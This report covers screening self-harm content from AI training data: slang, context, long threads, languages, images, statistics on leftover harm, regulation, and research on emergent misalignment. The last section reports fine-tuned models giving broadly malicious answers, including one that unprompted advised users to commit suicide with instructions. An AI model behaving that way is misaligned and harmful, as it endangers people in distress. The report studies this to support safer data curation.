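SuiChat-CN gives a rough idea of how much a list of plain terms would miss. Of the chat segments in which a member appeared to be at high risk, 37.6% contained only implicit signals, such as euphemisms, abbreviations and sound-alike words. The true share could be higher, because the researchers found the segments by searching for words on their own list and so missed conversations that contained none of them. The figure also describes risk to the people writing the messages rather than harmful answers.

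Slang also changes. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) notes that meanings in pro-eating disorder communities shift quickly and that members alter spellings to get around banned terms. A list of terms compiled in 2026 may therefore miss the slang in a web page from 2014, and many training corpora contain both old and recent pages.

It makes sense to build the slang list from the dataset itself. Wang and colleagues had a language model extract candidate expressions from real chats, then asked two psychology experts to remove the false positives, which left 3,508 entries. With such a list, a developer can replace each slang term in the unflagged answers with its plain meaning and score those answers again. If an answer's score jumps, the slang was probably hiding self-harm content from the filter. The matches should go to a judge or a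 human reviewer because many will be harmless, and the list should stay private because it could help people evade other filters.

### Answers that depend on other text

A filter that receives only the answer can't determine what "Probably, yes" affirms. Research on conversations gives some idea of how much the missing text matters.

Wang and colleagues tested models on whole chat segments, which averaged 19 messages, and on just the message that had raised suspicion. When the prompt included a few labelled examples, removing the other messages lowered Seed-OSS-36B's F1 score by 6 points but raised Qwen3-32B's by more than 5. After the researchers fine-tuned seven models on the task, all seven scored about 3 to 9 points lower without the surrounding messages.

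Most of this difference concerns writers' risk, but the label for inducing suicide or verbally abusing someone covers text that is much closer to a harmful answer. Even when given the surrounding messages, six leading models had accuracies on this class ranging from 59% for Kimi-K2 to 84% for DeepSeek-R1.

Qadir and colleagues found that context made less difference in young people's Instagram messages. Their classifier had to distinguish personal disclosures from talk about someone else's self-harm and from exaggeration, such as complaining that homework is killing you. Its accuracy was 89% on single messages and 91% with the surrounding conversation. The researchers had roughly doubled their data with reworded copies, so both figures may be too high if copies of the same conversation were in both the training and test sets. This study also examined what writers meant rather than what readers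 might do.

Tests of chatbot replies give more direct evidence on whole pairs. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) reports tests of five classifiers that were trained on questions with their answers, then given anywhere from none to all of the answer. With the first 30%, the classifiers reached about 85% to 95% of the score they got with the full answer, and for four of the five, most of the improvement came within the first 10%. So the answer adds information that the question lacks. The paper doesn't test answers without their questions, a case that matters more for very short replies.

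A dataset builder can check for both kinds of error in an answer-only filter by scoring each pair in a sample three times: the answer alone, the question alone, and the two together. If the pair scores much higher than the answer, the filter would probably miss it. If the pair scores much lower, the question explains an answer that looks alarming by itself, and the filter would flag it wrongly. People should read some pairs of each kind, because the scores may reflect only a distressing question.

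Pairing comments with the wrong question can also create a harmful answer that nobody gave. Suppose someone asks, "Would anyone miss me?" A commenter replies kindly, then asks, "Was that too blunt?", and a third person says, "No, not at all." A program that pairs every comment with the opening question will store "No, not at all" as an answer to "Would anyone miss me?" Developers can avoid this by keeping the record of what each comment replies to and pairing the question only with direct replies.

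### Harmful passages in long pages

Many classifiers process a fixed number of tokens and ignore the rest. If a filter reads only the first 1,024 tokens of a 6,000-token thread, it skips 83% of the text. Tools that score one sentence at a time avoid this limit but lose the context. Mendu and colleagues argue that this loss makes them fail on forum threads.

HarmFormer improved only slightly on average with a longer window, but that average includes short pages and pages that are harmful from the first line. It is therefore weak evidence of how much a longer window helps with threads in which only the last reply is dangerous.

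Reading only the first third of a forum thread can miss harmful replies, although the chatbot results might suggest that a third of a text is usually enough. A chatbot often makes clear at the start whether it will help or refuse, but the replies in a thread come from different people, and the tenth may be the only harmful one. When Wang and colleagues showed models only the beginning of each group chat, the models could recognise irrelevant chats from the first 30% but often failed to recognise suicide attempts until they had most of the conversation. This is again evidence about writers' risk, but it shows that important information can come late.

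The usual solution is to split a page into overlapping windows, score each one, and flag the page if any window exceeds the threshold. The overlap keeps a short passage from being cut in two. Scoring windows separately catches more harmful text but also causes more false alarms. A 6,000-token page needs seven windows of 1,024 tokens if each overlaps the previous one by 128. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless windows, and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag 1 − 0.99⁷, or 6.8%, of harmless pages of that length. A second filter can check the flagged windows.

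If someone describes their situation in a 1,100-token question, a filter with a limit of 1,024 tokens will never reach the answer. Developers should count the question-and-answer pairs that exceed the limit and shorten the question first.

Teams screening the data can test whether a reply's position affects detection by inserting a known harmful reply at the beginning, middle and end of otherwise harmless threads, then comparing recall for the three positions. A sharp drop towards the end means that the filter is cutting off later text or giving it too little weight.

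### Languages with few safety labels

A filter can work well in English and miss most harmful text in other languages. *CultureGuard* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-Guard-V2 detected 70% of harmful prompts in English but only 24% in Chinese, 20% in French, 18% in German and 11% in Japanese. Text is plentiful in all of these languages, so the filter was probably trained on too few safety examples in them. PolyGuard-Qwen, a multilingual model, did much better, with an F1 score of 77 in English and 61 to 64 in the other six languages tested. These tests covered harmful prompts in general, not self-harm answers.

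A filter can also flag harmless text because of the script it is written in. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes training data designed to stop the model from treating a non-Latin script as a sign of danger in itself. A developer should therefore measure the false-positive rate in each language as well as recall.

Labelling thousands of examples in every language would be very expensive. *CREST* (2025) describes a cheaper approach, which sorts 100 languages into groups, trains one classifier on translated safety examples in 13 of those languages, and relies on it to generalize to related ones. The approach is a sensible starting point for a language with no labels, but the classifier won't learn local slang from translated examples.

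Translating the whole dataset into English for an English filter can garble slang, as it did with the Korean posts. Translation models can also tone down toxic text, as Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Lost in Localization*. A harmful answer could then pass the filter in translation, and the model would be trained on the original.

Their work also shows how to make a local test set. They collected comments in Singlish, an English-based creole spoken in Singapore, and added examples that had fooled existing filters. Six people fluent in Singlish labelled 50 examples, and the researchers chose three language models whose labels agreed well with theirs. These models labelled all 1,341 examples by majority vote. Language professionals then prepared 20 checked translations each for Chinese, Malay and Tamil, and GPT-4o mini used these as a guide to translate the rest. A separate group of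 experts rated a sample.

The researchers tested 13 filters on the resulting 5,364 examples and found that they performed much worse across the local languages. Self-harm is one of the six categories, but its lower level covers suicidal thoughts, so a disclosure of such thoughts can count as a positive example. A screener could reuse the method but would need to relabel the texts for harm to readers. The test set should also include sentences that mix languages, because a program that sorts text by language may send them to the wrong filter.

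### Links and images

A text filter can't judge what is in an image or behind a link. Sukhija and colleagues analysed 199 threads from the more permissive of two forums and found 113 images across 67 of them. They left the images out of their main comparison because the other forum had none. In the other forum, they found an online document with detailed advice on caring for self-inflicted wounds. A reply such as "this helped me" followed by a link looks harmless whether the linked document is useful or dangerous.

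If the model trains only on text, images and their harm are mostly removed from the data, but a caption, a written description or a web address may remain, and the model could learn to repeat it. A developer can list the answers that consist mainly of a link, compare the addresses with a blocklist of sites that promote self-harm, and have trained reviewers open a sample of the rest. Replacing links in self-harm-related pairs with a neutral marker takes less work, but the developer should make an exception for links to crisis services.

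Models that also train on images need a filter that examines the image and text together. For most of the memes that Chen and colleagues collected, neither the image nor the text was enough on its own to interpret the meme. The best text-only model classified the severity of suicidal expression with a macro F1 of 50, the best image-only model scored 27, and Gemini 3 Pro, given both, scored 72. Gemini is also a far more capable model, so having both explains only part of its lead.

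Chen and colleagues also ran the memes through three moderation models. The models flagged as self-harm 39% to 62% of the memes that expressed suicidal thoughts and 14% to 30% of those labelled as having no suicidal severity. Leaving a meme unflagged isn't necessarily a mistake, because the researchers labelled what each meme expressed, not whether it could harm a viewer. Developers can test their own filter by scoring the text, the image and the combination separately, then reviewing cases in which only the combination scores high.

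### Calm, factual-sounding advice

Some harmful answers are direct but contain no alarming words. *Mitigating Covertly Unsafe Text within Natural Language Systems* (2022) calls text "covertly unsafe" if it isn't overtly violent but would cause physical harm if someone followed it. Recognising the danger requires knowing what would happen. Levy and colleagues built SafeText to test for this kind of advice.

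Harmful answers may be hardest to find when they concern disordered eating. *Blurring the Boundaries*, a study of eating-disorder recovery videos on TikTok, describes a range from open advocacy of disordered eating to subtle reinforcement through calorie figures and body comparisons. *Food Noise & False Safety* (2026) warns that models trained on such web text may present harmful eating practices as ordinary nutrition advice. A diet tip may be reasonable for one person and dangerous for someone who has just described an eating disorder, so the filter needs the question as well as the answer.

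Quality filters offer little protection. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) compared two of them with filters that detect harmful text. The first quality filter, trained to favour text like Wikipedia's, removed 15% of all sentences but kept 93.5% of those the harm filters classed as harmful. The second removed 45% of all sentences and kept 69.3% of the harmful ones. The harmful share of the remaining text therefore rose by about 10% with the first filter and 26% with the second. These figures cover harmful language in general, not self-harm alone.

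An LLM judge has the best chance of catching these answers, but the models that Zhang and colleagues tested sometimes missed usable instructions even when prompted to look for them. The prompt should tell the judge to consider what could happen if this particular person followed the advice, as well as whether the text is harmful.

A test set like SafeText, which has a safe and an unsafe answer to each question, can show whether the filter distinguishes the two. A clinician should write or select the answers so that both have the same tone, length and level of detail. If the filter gives them similar scores, developers can send every answer about weight, fasting or medicines to a stronger judge, whatever its first score, and have a clinician read a sample of those that pass. This extra work is worthwhile because examples that look harmless can still change how a model behaves.

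## Estimating how much harmful text remains after filtering

A filter's test scores don't directly measure how many harmful answers remain in the dataset. For example, if 4,000 of 1,000,000 question-and-answer pairs (0.4%) are harmful, a filter with a recall of 0.83 catches 3,320 of them and misses 680. The 0.4% rate and the recall come from Mendu and colleagues, who measured them on web pages, so the figures for a real set of pairs could be very different. The table shows the other results at two false-positive rates.

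| | False-positive rate 1% | False-positive rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful pairs flagged | 3,320 | 3,320 |
| Harmless pairs flagged | 9,960 | 996 |
| Precision | 25% | 77% |
| Retained set | 986,720 | 995,684 |
| Harmful pairs in the retained set | 680 | 680 |

The second filter removes far fewer harmless answers, but both filters leave the same 680 harmful pairs in the training data. Precision therefore doesn't measure how much harmful text remains.

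Accuracy, the share of all pairs that the filter labels correctly, is even less useful. The first filter's accuracy is 98.9%, but a filter that flagged nothing would score 99.6%. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) gives the example of a filter that removes any news-site comment containing one of ten keywords. Of about 1.7 million comments, 100,000 were toxic. The filter's accuracy was nearly 95%, but its recall was only 33%.

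The figure of 680 is also uncertain, because the confidence interval for that recall runs from about 0.55 to 0.95. The filter would miss 1,800 of the 4,000 harmful pairs at the lower limit and 200 at the upper limit.

### Why precision on a test set does not carry over

A random test set of 1,000 pairs would contain about four harmful ones, too few to test anything, so developers add more. This makes recall easier to measure but inflates precision. If *p* is the prevalence, *R* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, then

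precision = *pR* / (*pR* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

A filter with a recall of 0.83 and a false-positive rate of 1% has a precision of 99% on a test set that is half harmful, 90% on one that is a tenth harmful, and 25% on the full dataset.

The F1 score has the same problem because it includes precision. In *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (2026), a study of matching company names, a classifier that labels every example positive has an F1 score of 98.6 on a group that is 97.3% positive and 18.5 on a group that is 10.2% positive. The study therefore reports recall for each group, since recall depends only on the positive examples.

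A developer could use the dataset's own prevalence in the formula, but the measured false-positive rate and recall may not apply to the dataset either, because both depend on how difficult the test examples are.

The safest way to find the filter's precision on the real dataset is to label a random sample of the pairs it flagged. In the 1% case, labeling 400 of the 13,280 flagged pairs would give an estimate of 25%, give or take about 4 percentage points. This takes few labels because harmful pairs are common among the flagged ones.

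Skipping this check can make recall look much too high. Wei and colleagues estimated how many personal attacks Reddit moderators had removed from six subreddits. They had no complete record of the removed comments, so they assumed that every removed comment was an attack and presented the results as upper limits. The estimated recall was 10% for a politics forum and 84% for a legal advice forum, but the legal forum's moderators also remove many off-topic comments. In the worked example, treating all 13,280 flagged pairs as harmful would raise the apparent recall from 83% to 95%.

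### Sampling the retained set

To count the misses, someone has to read pairs that the filter passed. In the 1% case, about 1 in 1,450 of those pairs is harmful. A random sample of 3,000 would contain two harmful pairs on average, and about one sample in eight would contain none.

Harmful pairs may remain in the retained set even if a random sample of it contains none. By the "rule of three", if a random sample of *n* pairs contains no harmful ones, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. For a sample of 3,000 pairs, the limit is 0.1%, which still allows nearly 1,000 harmful pairs in the retained set.

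Finding two harmful pairs isn't much more informative. The 95% interval for the number remaining then runs from about 80 to 2,400. The filter caught 3,320, so its recall would be somewhere between 58% and 98%.

Larger samples help, but the cost rises quickly as harmful text gets rarer. Wei and colleagues calculated how many random labels it takes to estimate a rate to within 20% of its true value, with 95% confidence:

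| True rate | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 865 |
| 1% | 9,508 |
| 0.1% | 95,941 |

The retained set in the example has a rate of about 0.07%, so the same formula gives roughly 139,000 labels, which would mean reading a seventh of the dataset.

A developer could instead sample the whole dataset before filtering and count how many of the harmful pairs the filter catches. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020), a paper on testing classifiers for rare events, gives the variance of the resulting recall estimate as

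*R*(1 − *R*) / (*Nε*)

where *N* is the number of labels and *ε* is the share of harmful examples. With 3,000 labels, the sample would contain about 12 harmful pairs and the margin of error would be about 21 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 54,000 labels.

Labelling mistakes also matter more when harmful pairs are this rare. If a labeller wrongly marks one in 1,000 harmless pairs as harmful, a sample of 3,000 will contain about three false alarms and two real cases, and the estimate will be more than double the true rate. A second person should check every pair the first marks as harmful, which takes little time because there are so few. Harmful pairs that the labeller misses are harder to catch, because nobody rereads the thousands of pairs marked harmless unless the developer arranges it.

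### Looking where misses are more likely

Stratified sampling divides the retained set into groups, labels a random sample from each, and weights the results by the size of the groups. If group *h* contains *N_h* of the *N* retained pairs, and a share *p_h* of its sample is harmful, the estimated rate is

*p* = Σ (*N_h* / *N*) × *p_h*

With the weights, a developer can sample one group much more heavily without biasing the estimate. The obvious group to oversample is pairs that scored just below the filter's threshold. A developer might also oversample pairs from mental-health and dieting forums, pairs in languages with few safety labels, and answers about weight or medicines.

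Suppose 500 of the 680 missed pairs are among the 50,000 with the highest scores in the retained set, and the other 180 are scattered among the remaining 936,720. A developer labels 1,500 pairs from each group. The first sample should contain about 15 harmful pairs, enough to estimate that the group holds roughly 280 to 820. The developer can also study these misses, whereas a random sample of 3,000 from the whole retained set would contain only about two.

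The second sample will probably contain no harmful pairs, which would only show that the low-scoring group has fewer than about 1,900 of them. About one such sample in four will contain at least one, and each one found adds 624 to the estimate, because each labelled pair represents 624 pairs in the group. Sampling near the threshold can therefore readily show that a filter misses a lot, but not that it misses little. The developer still needs many labels from the low-scoring pairs, because the harmful answers that a filter gets completely wrong end up there.

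Published tests show a moderate reduction in the number of labels needed. Wei and colleagues recommend dividing the text into equal-sized groups by a classifier's score, labelling a small pilot sample from each, and then assigning more labels to the groups where the pilot results vary most. In a simulation with the news-site comments, the best version needed about half as many labels as random sampling. On the six subreddits, it needed 15% to 42% fewer, even though they had trained the classifier on a different subreddit. Because people make the final judgement, an inaccurate classifier only wastes labels.

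*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) reports a larger gain on a simpler task, finding paragraphs about wages in notes from a central bank's conversations with firms. The researchers sampled 60 paragraphs from each of ten score groups and repeated this 1,000 times. The spread of their recall estimates was 0.014, compared with 0.034 for random sampling. But their model classed about 7% of the paragraphs as about wages, roughly 100 times the share of harmful pairs in the example's retained set. Wei and colleagues found that dividing the data into more groups stops helping when the target is rare, because each group gets too few pilot labels.

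### Comparing two filters

A second filter can search the low-scoring pairs far more cheaply than people can. At the price Waibl and colleagues give for GPT-5.2 with a short prompt, scoring all 986,720 retained pairs would cost about $940. If the model flagged 80% of the missed harmful pairs and 0.5% of the harmless ones, people would read about 5,500 flagged pairs and find 544 harmful ones. They would have to read almost 800,000 randomly chosen pairs to find that many.

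The developer can also estimate the total number of harmful pairs from the overlap between two filters, a method that ecologists use to count animals. If filter A catches *a* harmful pairs, filter B catches *b*, and *m* of those pairs are caught by both, the estimated total is *ab*/*m*. For example, if A catches 3,320, B catches 3,000 and they share 2,490, the estimate is 4,000, which matches the true total.

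This method works only if B catches the pairs that A missed at the same rate as the pairs that A found. Two filters that both struggle with indirect wording will share more pairs than the method assumes. If they share 2,800 pairs, the estimated total falls to 3,557 and the number that A appears to have missed drops from 680 to 237. The method is therefore likely to underestimate how much harmful text remains, especially if one filter was trained on the other's labels or both use the same underlying model, so the result is better treated as a minimum. People also have to confirm which flagged pairs are harmful, or shared false alarms will distort the count.

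Reading the answers on which filters disagree is useful even without an estimate. *A Graph-based Stratified Sampling Methodology for the Analysis of (Underground) Forums* (2023) compares classifiers trained on two samples of forum posts. The researchers relabelled 500 posts on which the classifiers disagreed, 100 for each class, to see which classifier was right. One had labelled a question about why anyone would unverify a PayPal account as an offer to trade stolen credentials. Doing the same with two self-harm filters would show which kinds of answers each one gets wrong, but not what both miss.

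### Planting known examples

A developer can estimate a filter's recall by adding known harmful pairs to the dataset before filtering, for example 200, and counting how many the filter flags. If it flags 166, its recall on them is 83%, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. Getting a similar margin from a random sample of the dataset would require labeling tens of thousands of pairs, because harmful pairs are rare.

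Planting also tests the whole process, so it can reveal failures that a separate test of the filter would miss. A harmful pair can survive because a program cut off the end of a long answer, the judge returned no verdict, or someone ran the filter on the wrong file. Each planted pair needs a hidden identifier so that the developer can remove any that remain before training.

The result applies only to the kinds of answer the developer planted. Suppose the filter catches 95% of explicit harmful answers and 50% of indirect ones. Its overall recall is 86% if four-fifths of the harmful answers in the dataset are explicit, but 68% if only two-fifths are. A developer should therefore report recall for each kind separately, and use samples of the retained set to learn which kinds are common.

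The planted pairs must also exclude any examples that the developer used to train the filter, choose its threshold or write its prompt, because those will make the filter look better than it is. Examples that were easy to find will have the same effect. Mendu and colleagues, for instance, tried their broad prompt on search-engine results, and pages that turn up in a search for a harmful topic probably state that topic openly.

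### Choosing the threshold

The table extends the worked example with invented results for a higher and a lower threshold.

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Harmful pairs missed | Harmless pairs removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 0.1% | 1,600 | 996 |
| Middle | 83% | 1% | 680 | 9,960 |
| Low | 95% | 5% | 200 | 49,800 |

Moving from the high threshold to the middle one catches 920 more harmful pairs and removes 8,964 more harmless ones, or about 10 harmless pairs for each additional harmful one. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one removes 83 more harmless pairs for each additional harmful one. The middle threshold is the best of the three if missing a harmful pair is between 10 and 83 times as bad as removing a harmless one. If missing a harmful pair is worse than that, the low threshold is best.

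Nobody knows the true ratio, but most developers can say whether it is closer to 5 or to 500. The ratio also varies within a dataset. For example, wrongly removing a supportive reply to someone in distress probably does more harm than wrongly removing a generic diet tip.

For a single pair, the rule is to remove it if its probability of being harmful is greater than

*W* / (*W* + *M*)

where *W* is the cost of a wrongful removal and *M* the cost of a miss. If a miss is 20 times as bad, the developer should remove every pair with more than a 4.8% chance of being harmful. Most of the pairs just above that line will be harmless.

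But a classifier's score is often not a real probability. Developers commonly train classifiers on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, as Wei and colleagues did. If half of all texts were harmful, a text that such a classifier scored at 0.5 would have a 50% chance of being harmful. In a dataset where only 0.4% of texts are harmful, that chance falls to about 0.4%, and the 4.8% cut-off corresponds to a score of about 0.93. This conversion assumes that the classifier's scores were accurate on the balanced data, so the developer should check it by labelling some pairs near the proposed threshold.

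In a cascade, a false alarm at the first stage adds only a little expense or reading time, so the same rule gives a much lower first threshold. After choosing a threshold, the developer should measure final recall on a fresh set of labelled pairs, because the threshold will perform slightly better on the pairs used to choose it than on new ones.

### What official rules require

*Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and applies to companies that offer generative AI services to the public. They must check a random sample from each data source before and after collecting from it. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", they may not use the source. They must also filter all training data before using it.

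An appendix gives reference methods for checking the filtered data. For each type of data, such as text or images, assessors examine at least 4,000 random items by hand, and at least 96% of them must pass. They also use keywords or classifiers to check at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that portion must pass.

These limits are far too loose to detect a problem with self-harm answers. A sample of 4,000 pairs from the unfiltered dataset in the worked example would contain about 16 harmful pairs, and the standard allows 160 failures. The filter with a 1% false-positive rate flags 1.3% of the unfiltered dataset, which is also within the 2% limit. The pass rates cover all risks together, so other kinds of content could still make the dataset fail.

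The standard lists 31 risks but does not name self-harm among them. The closest is endangering another person's physical or mental health. Classifiers are supposed to cover all 31 risks. The keyword library must have at least 10,000 entries, but it only has to cover the 17 risks in the first two groups, which include political, violent, sexual, false and discriminatory content. The health risk is in a later group, so a company could meet the keyword requirement without including any terms for self-harm.

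A companion standard for pretraining and fine-tuning data requires developers to record where each data sample came from, including web addresses, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. These records would make it easier to sample risky sources more heavily.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but it doesn't set a pass rate. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls for a "general description" of measures to avoid or remove content that is illegal under EU law, such as blocklists, keywords and classifiers. It mentions child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and unauthorised use of protected works, but not self-harm. It doesn't require companies to report a filter's recall, the size of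 any sample, or the amount of harmful text that remains, or to reveal details of their internal practices.

The template asks what kinds of website a company crawled, such as forums, and which domains supplied the most content. A reader might therefore learn that a model was trained on a particular advice forum, but not how well the company screened the forum's text.

Many summaries contain less than the template calls for. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for summaries in January 2026 and found four, plus a similar document from Microsoft, but none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. More companies published summaries around 2 August 2026, when the EU became able to enforce the rule. By early December, the AI Accountability Lab's public tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, had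 recorded 80 summaries and 46 models that appeared to need one but had none.

Descriptions of filtering can be vague. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab criticises Microsoft for writing that it "may use" certain measures against illegal content, which leaves open whether it did. The Lab also found no relevant measures in the illegal content section of xAI's summary for Grok. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

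Even a complete summary wouldn't show how well a filter works. Blankvoort and colleagues gave the Swiss model Apertus full marks for its section on data processing, but their scoring follows the template, which doesn't call for error rates. The EU's Digital Services Act, by contrast, requires social media platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Wei and colleagues argue that this should mean precision and recall. A developer could voluntarily report both figures for a training-data filter in the space for additional comments that most sections of the template include.

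## What models learn from the data that remains

In the worked example, filtering left 680 harmful answers among almost a million question-and-answer pairs. Good answers may outweigh so few bad ones during training, leaving the model's behavior unchanged. But they might also change how the model treats people who ask about unrelated topics. Researchers have tested both possibilities, mostly with bad advice on other subjects, so the results apply to self-harm only indirectly.

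### Public answers that broke content rules

The closest test to training on unscreened forum data comes from OpenAI. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 1,876 publicly available, human-written question-and-answer pairs. They chose pairs that violated OpenAI's content policy or were broken, for example because the text mentioned a graph the model couldn't see. For comparison, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 benign pairs from the same dataset.

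The researchers then asked the models 44 questions, such as how to make money quickly or what to do about a hangover, and had GPT-4o grade the answers. An answer counted as misaligned if it showed intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

Some models fine-tuned on human-written data gave misaligned answers, but they also produced a lot of garbled text, and misalignment increased with incoherence. After the researchers excluded models that were too incoherent, misalignment was below 1% for every human-written dataset they tested, including faulty maths solutions and code with security flaws. The bad datasets produced only slightly more misalignment than the good ones, and not consistently.

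This is weak evidence that harmful answers are safe to leave in. The researchers don't say how many of the 1,876 pairs violated the policy, or whether any were about self-harm. A pair could also count as a violation because of its question, even if the answer was supportive. Only four of the 44 test questions came from vulnerable users, so a model that had learned to give dangerous answers to people in distress could still have scored well.

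The coherent models may also have seen only part of the data, because the researchers used earlier versions of models that became very incoherent. The garbling appeared after 5 to 10 training steps, which is 320 to 640 examples at the researchers' usual setting. They don't rule out a stronger effect from human-written data that is more clearly malicious.

### A model that recommended suicide unprompted

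OpenAI also uses a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o for internal evaluations. The company removed safety-related questions and refusals from the model's training data, then trained it to answer every request, including requests for cruel insults and self-harm instructions.

This model had a misalignment score of 7% before any further fine-tuning. In about half of the misaligned answers, or roughly 3.5% of all answers, it advised the user to commit suicide and gave instructions. The users had only asked ordinary questions about how to handle a problem in their lives. Wang and colleagues think this behaviour spread from the helpful-only training, in which the model had learned to give self-harm instructions to people who requested them.

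The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the self-harm examples, because the model also learned to comply with many other dangerous requests and had no safety training to counteract them. Still, it suggests that a training pair in which someone asks for help harming themselves and gets it could affect more than the model's answers to similar requests.

The researchers then fine-tuned the helpful-only model on other data. The table shows some of the results.

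| Further fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 7.3% |
| Correct health advice written by a model | 0.0% |
| Human-written solutions to programming problems | 17.2% |
| Human-written Python code | 18.9% |
| Human-written code with security flaws | 24.9% |
| Bad health advice written by a model | 61.1% |

Fine-tuning a slightly misaligned model on harmless code more than doubled its misalignment score. The misaligned answers were mostly of the same kinds as before, so the model probably recommended suicide more often, even though the code had nothing to do with self-harm. Even a perfect self-harm filter on this fine-tuning data would have made no difference, because the problem was already in the model. The researchers don't know whether other slightly misaligned models would react the same way.

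Correct health advice had the opposite effect and lowered the score to zero. A developer who removes good answers about health along with harmful ones may therefore lose examples that make the model safer.

### How much bad advice it takes

Model-written bad advice has a much stronger effect than the human-written answers did. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws and found that it then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrowly bad examples.

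Wang and colleagues extended the experiment to advice. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, careers and car maintenance. For each question, it also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one.

Fine-tuning on wrong answers in any of the eight fields made ordinary GPT-4o broadly misaligned, with scores of about 60% after bad health or car advice. One model fine-tuned on bad car advice suggested bank robbery to a user who needed money. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones. This may be partly because models trained on obviously wrong answers gave more absurd replies, which the researchers did not count as misaligned.

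The researchers also mixed good and bad examples while keeping the total at 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health examples were subtly wrong, but with code it appeared only when 75% of the examples were insecure. About 0.07% of the retained set in the worked example is harmful, which is less than 1/300 of the 25% figure. But the researchers warn that 25% is not a safe limit, because attackers in earlier studies changed models' behaviour by planting much smaller shares of bad data.

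Kim and colleagues found effects at lower shares when they tested the same kind of behaviour that the training data contained. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on AdvisorQA, their collection of Reddit advice, and varied the share that came from the unethical forum. A classifier then scored how harmless the model's advice was, with 1 being the safest. Before this fine-tuning, the model scored 0.78.

| Unsafe advice in the training data | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning and DPO | After fine-tuning and PPO |
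|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| 5% | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| 10% | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| 14% | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

When 5% of the advice in the training data was unsafe, the fine-tuned model was still safer than the original, but at 10% it was slightly less safe. At 14%, about a third of the model's advice was unsafe, compared with 13% when it was trained only on safe advice. The unsafe share of its advice rose by 21 percentage points when the unsafe share of the training data rose by 14. The researchers conclude that unsafe advice is easier to learn than safe advice.

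That conclusion depends on a classifier the researchers had built in an earlier project from posts on the same two forums, so the classifier may react partly to the unethical forum's style. The pattern is still worrying because the training examples are real forum answers and the effect appears well below 25%.

The researchers explain why the two later training methods, DPO and PPO, differ. DPO moves the model towards the mix of safe and unsafe advice in the data, which helps if unsafe advice is more common in the model's answers than in the data. PPO rewards answers that are rated highly by a scorer trained on votes, and those ratings don't take safety into account. A developer who uses forum votes as a reward therefore has more reason to screen the answers first.

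The share of bad examples seems to matter more than the number. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on bad career advice alone. About 295 randomly chosen examples produced roughly as much misalignment as the full set of 5,900. Wang and colleagues, however, mixed 300 bad examples with 5,700 good ones and measured no misalignment. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different models and topics, but it suggests that good examples counteract bad ones. A large, varied dataset is therefore probably safer than a small fine-tuning set taken from a few mental-health forums, even if both contain the same number of harmful answers.

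Fine-tuning on good examples can also repair much of the damage. Wang and colleagues took a model misaligned by training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on 120 examples of secure code, which cut its misalignment to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice cut it to 0.5%, but that model was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. By analogy, general good advice might stop a model from being broadly malicious while leaving it prone to bad answers about self-harm. The researchers recommend taking the most care when checking data used near the end of training, since even a little of it can have a large effect.

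### Why model-written text may matter more

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find out how bad car advice can affect answers about money. This tool breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, many of which correspond to a recognisable kind of text. One feature became more active in all the misaligned models. In web text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it in ordinary GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned models reduced their misalignment.

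Another feature is most active on long passages of sarcastic bad advice. The researchers think that models learn many such characters during pretraining. Fine-tuning on bad advice, they think, strengthens the characters most likely to have given it, so the model also shows more of those characters' other behaviour. If so, jokes and cruelty in pretraining data could affect how a model behaves after fine-tuning, even if it rarely imitates them before.

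The toxic persona feature can also give early warning of misalignment. Its activity rose substantially when only 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, before the test questions revealed any. It was not very active in models fine-tuned on the human-written datasets.

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up to this research, reports that other features weaken in misaligned models, including those for answers in question-and-answer text, lifestyle advice and supportive advice from peers. Supportive forum replies may therefore help build the behaviour that bad advice undermines, though this weakening doesn't prove that such replies protect a model.

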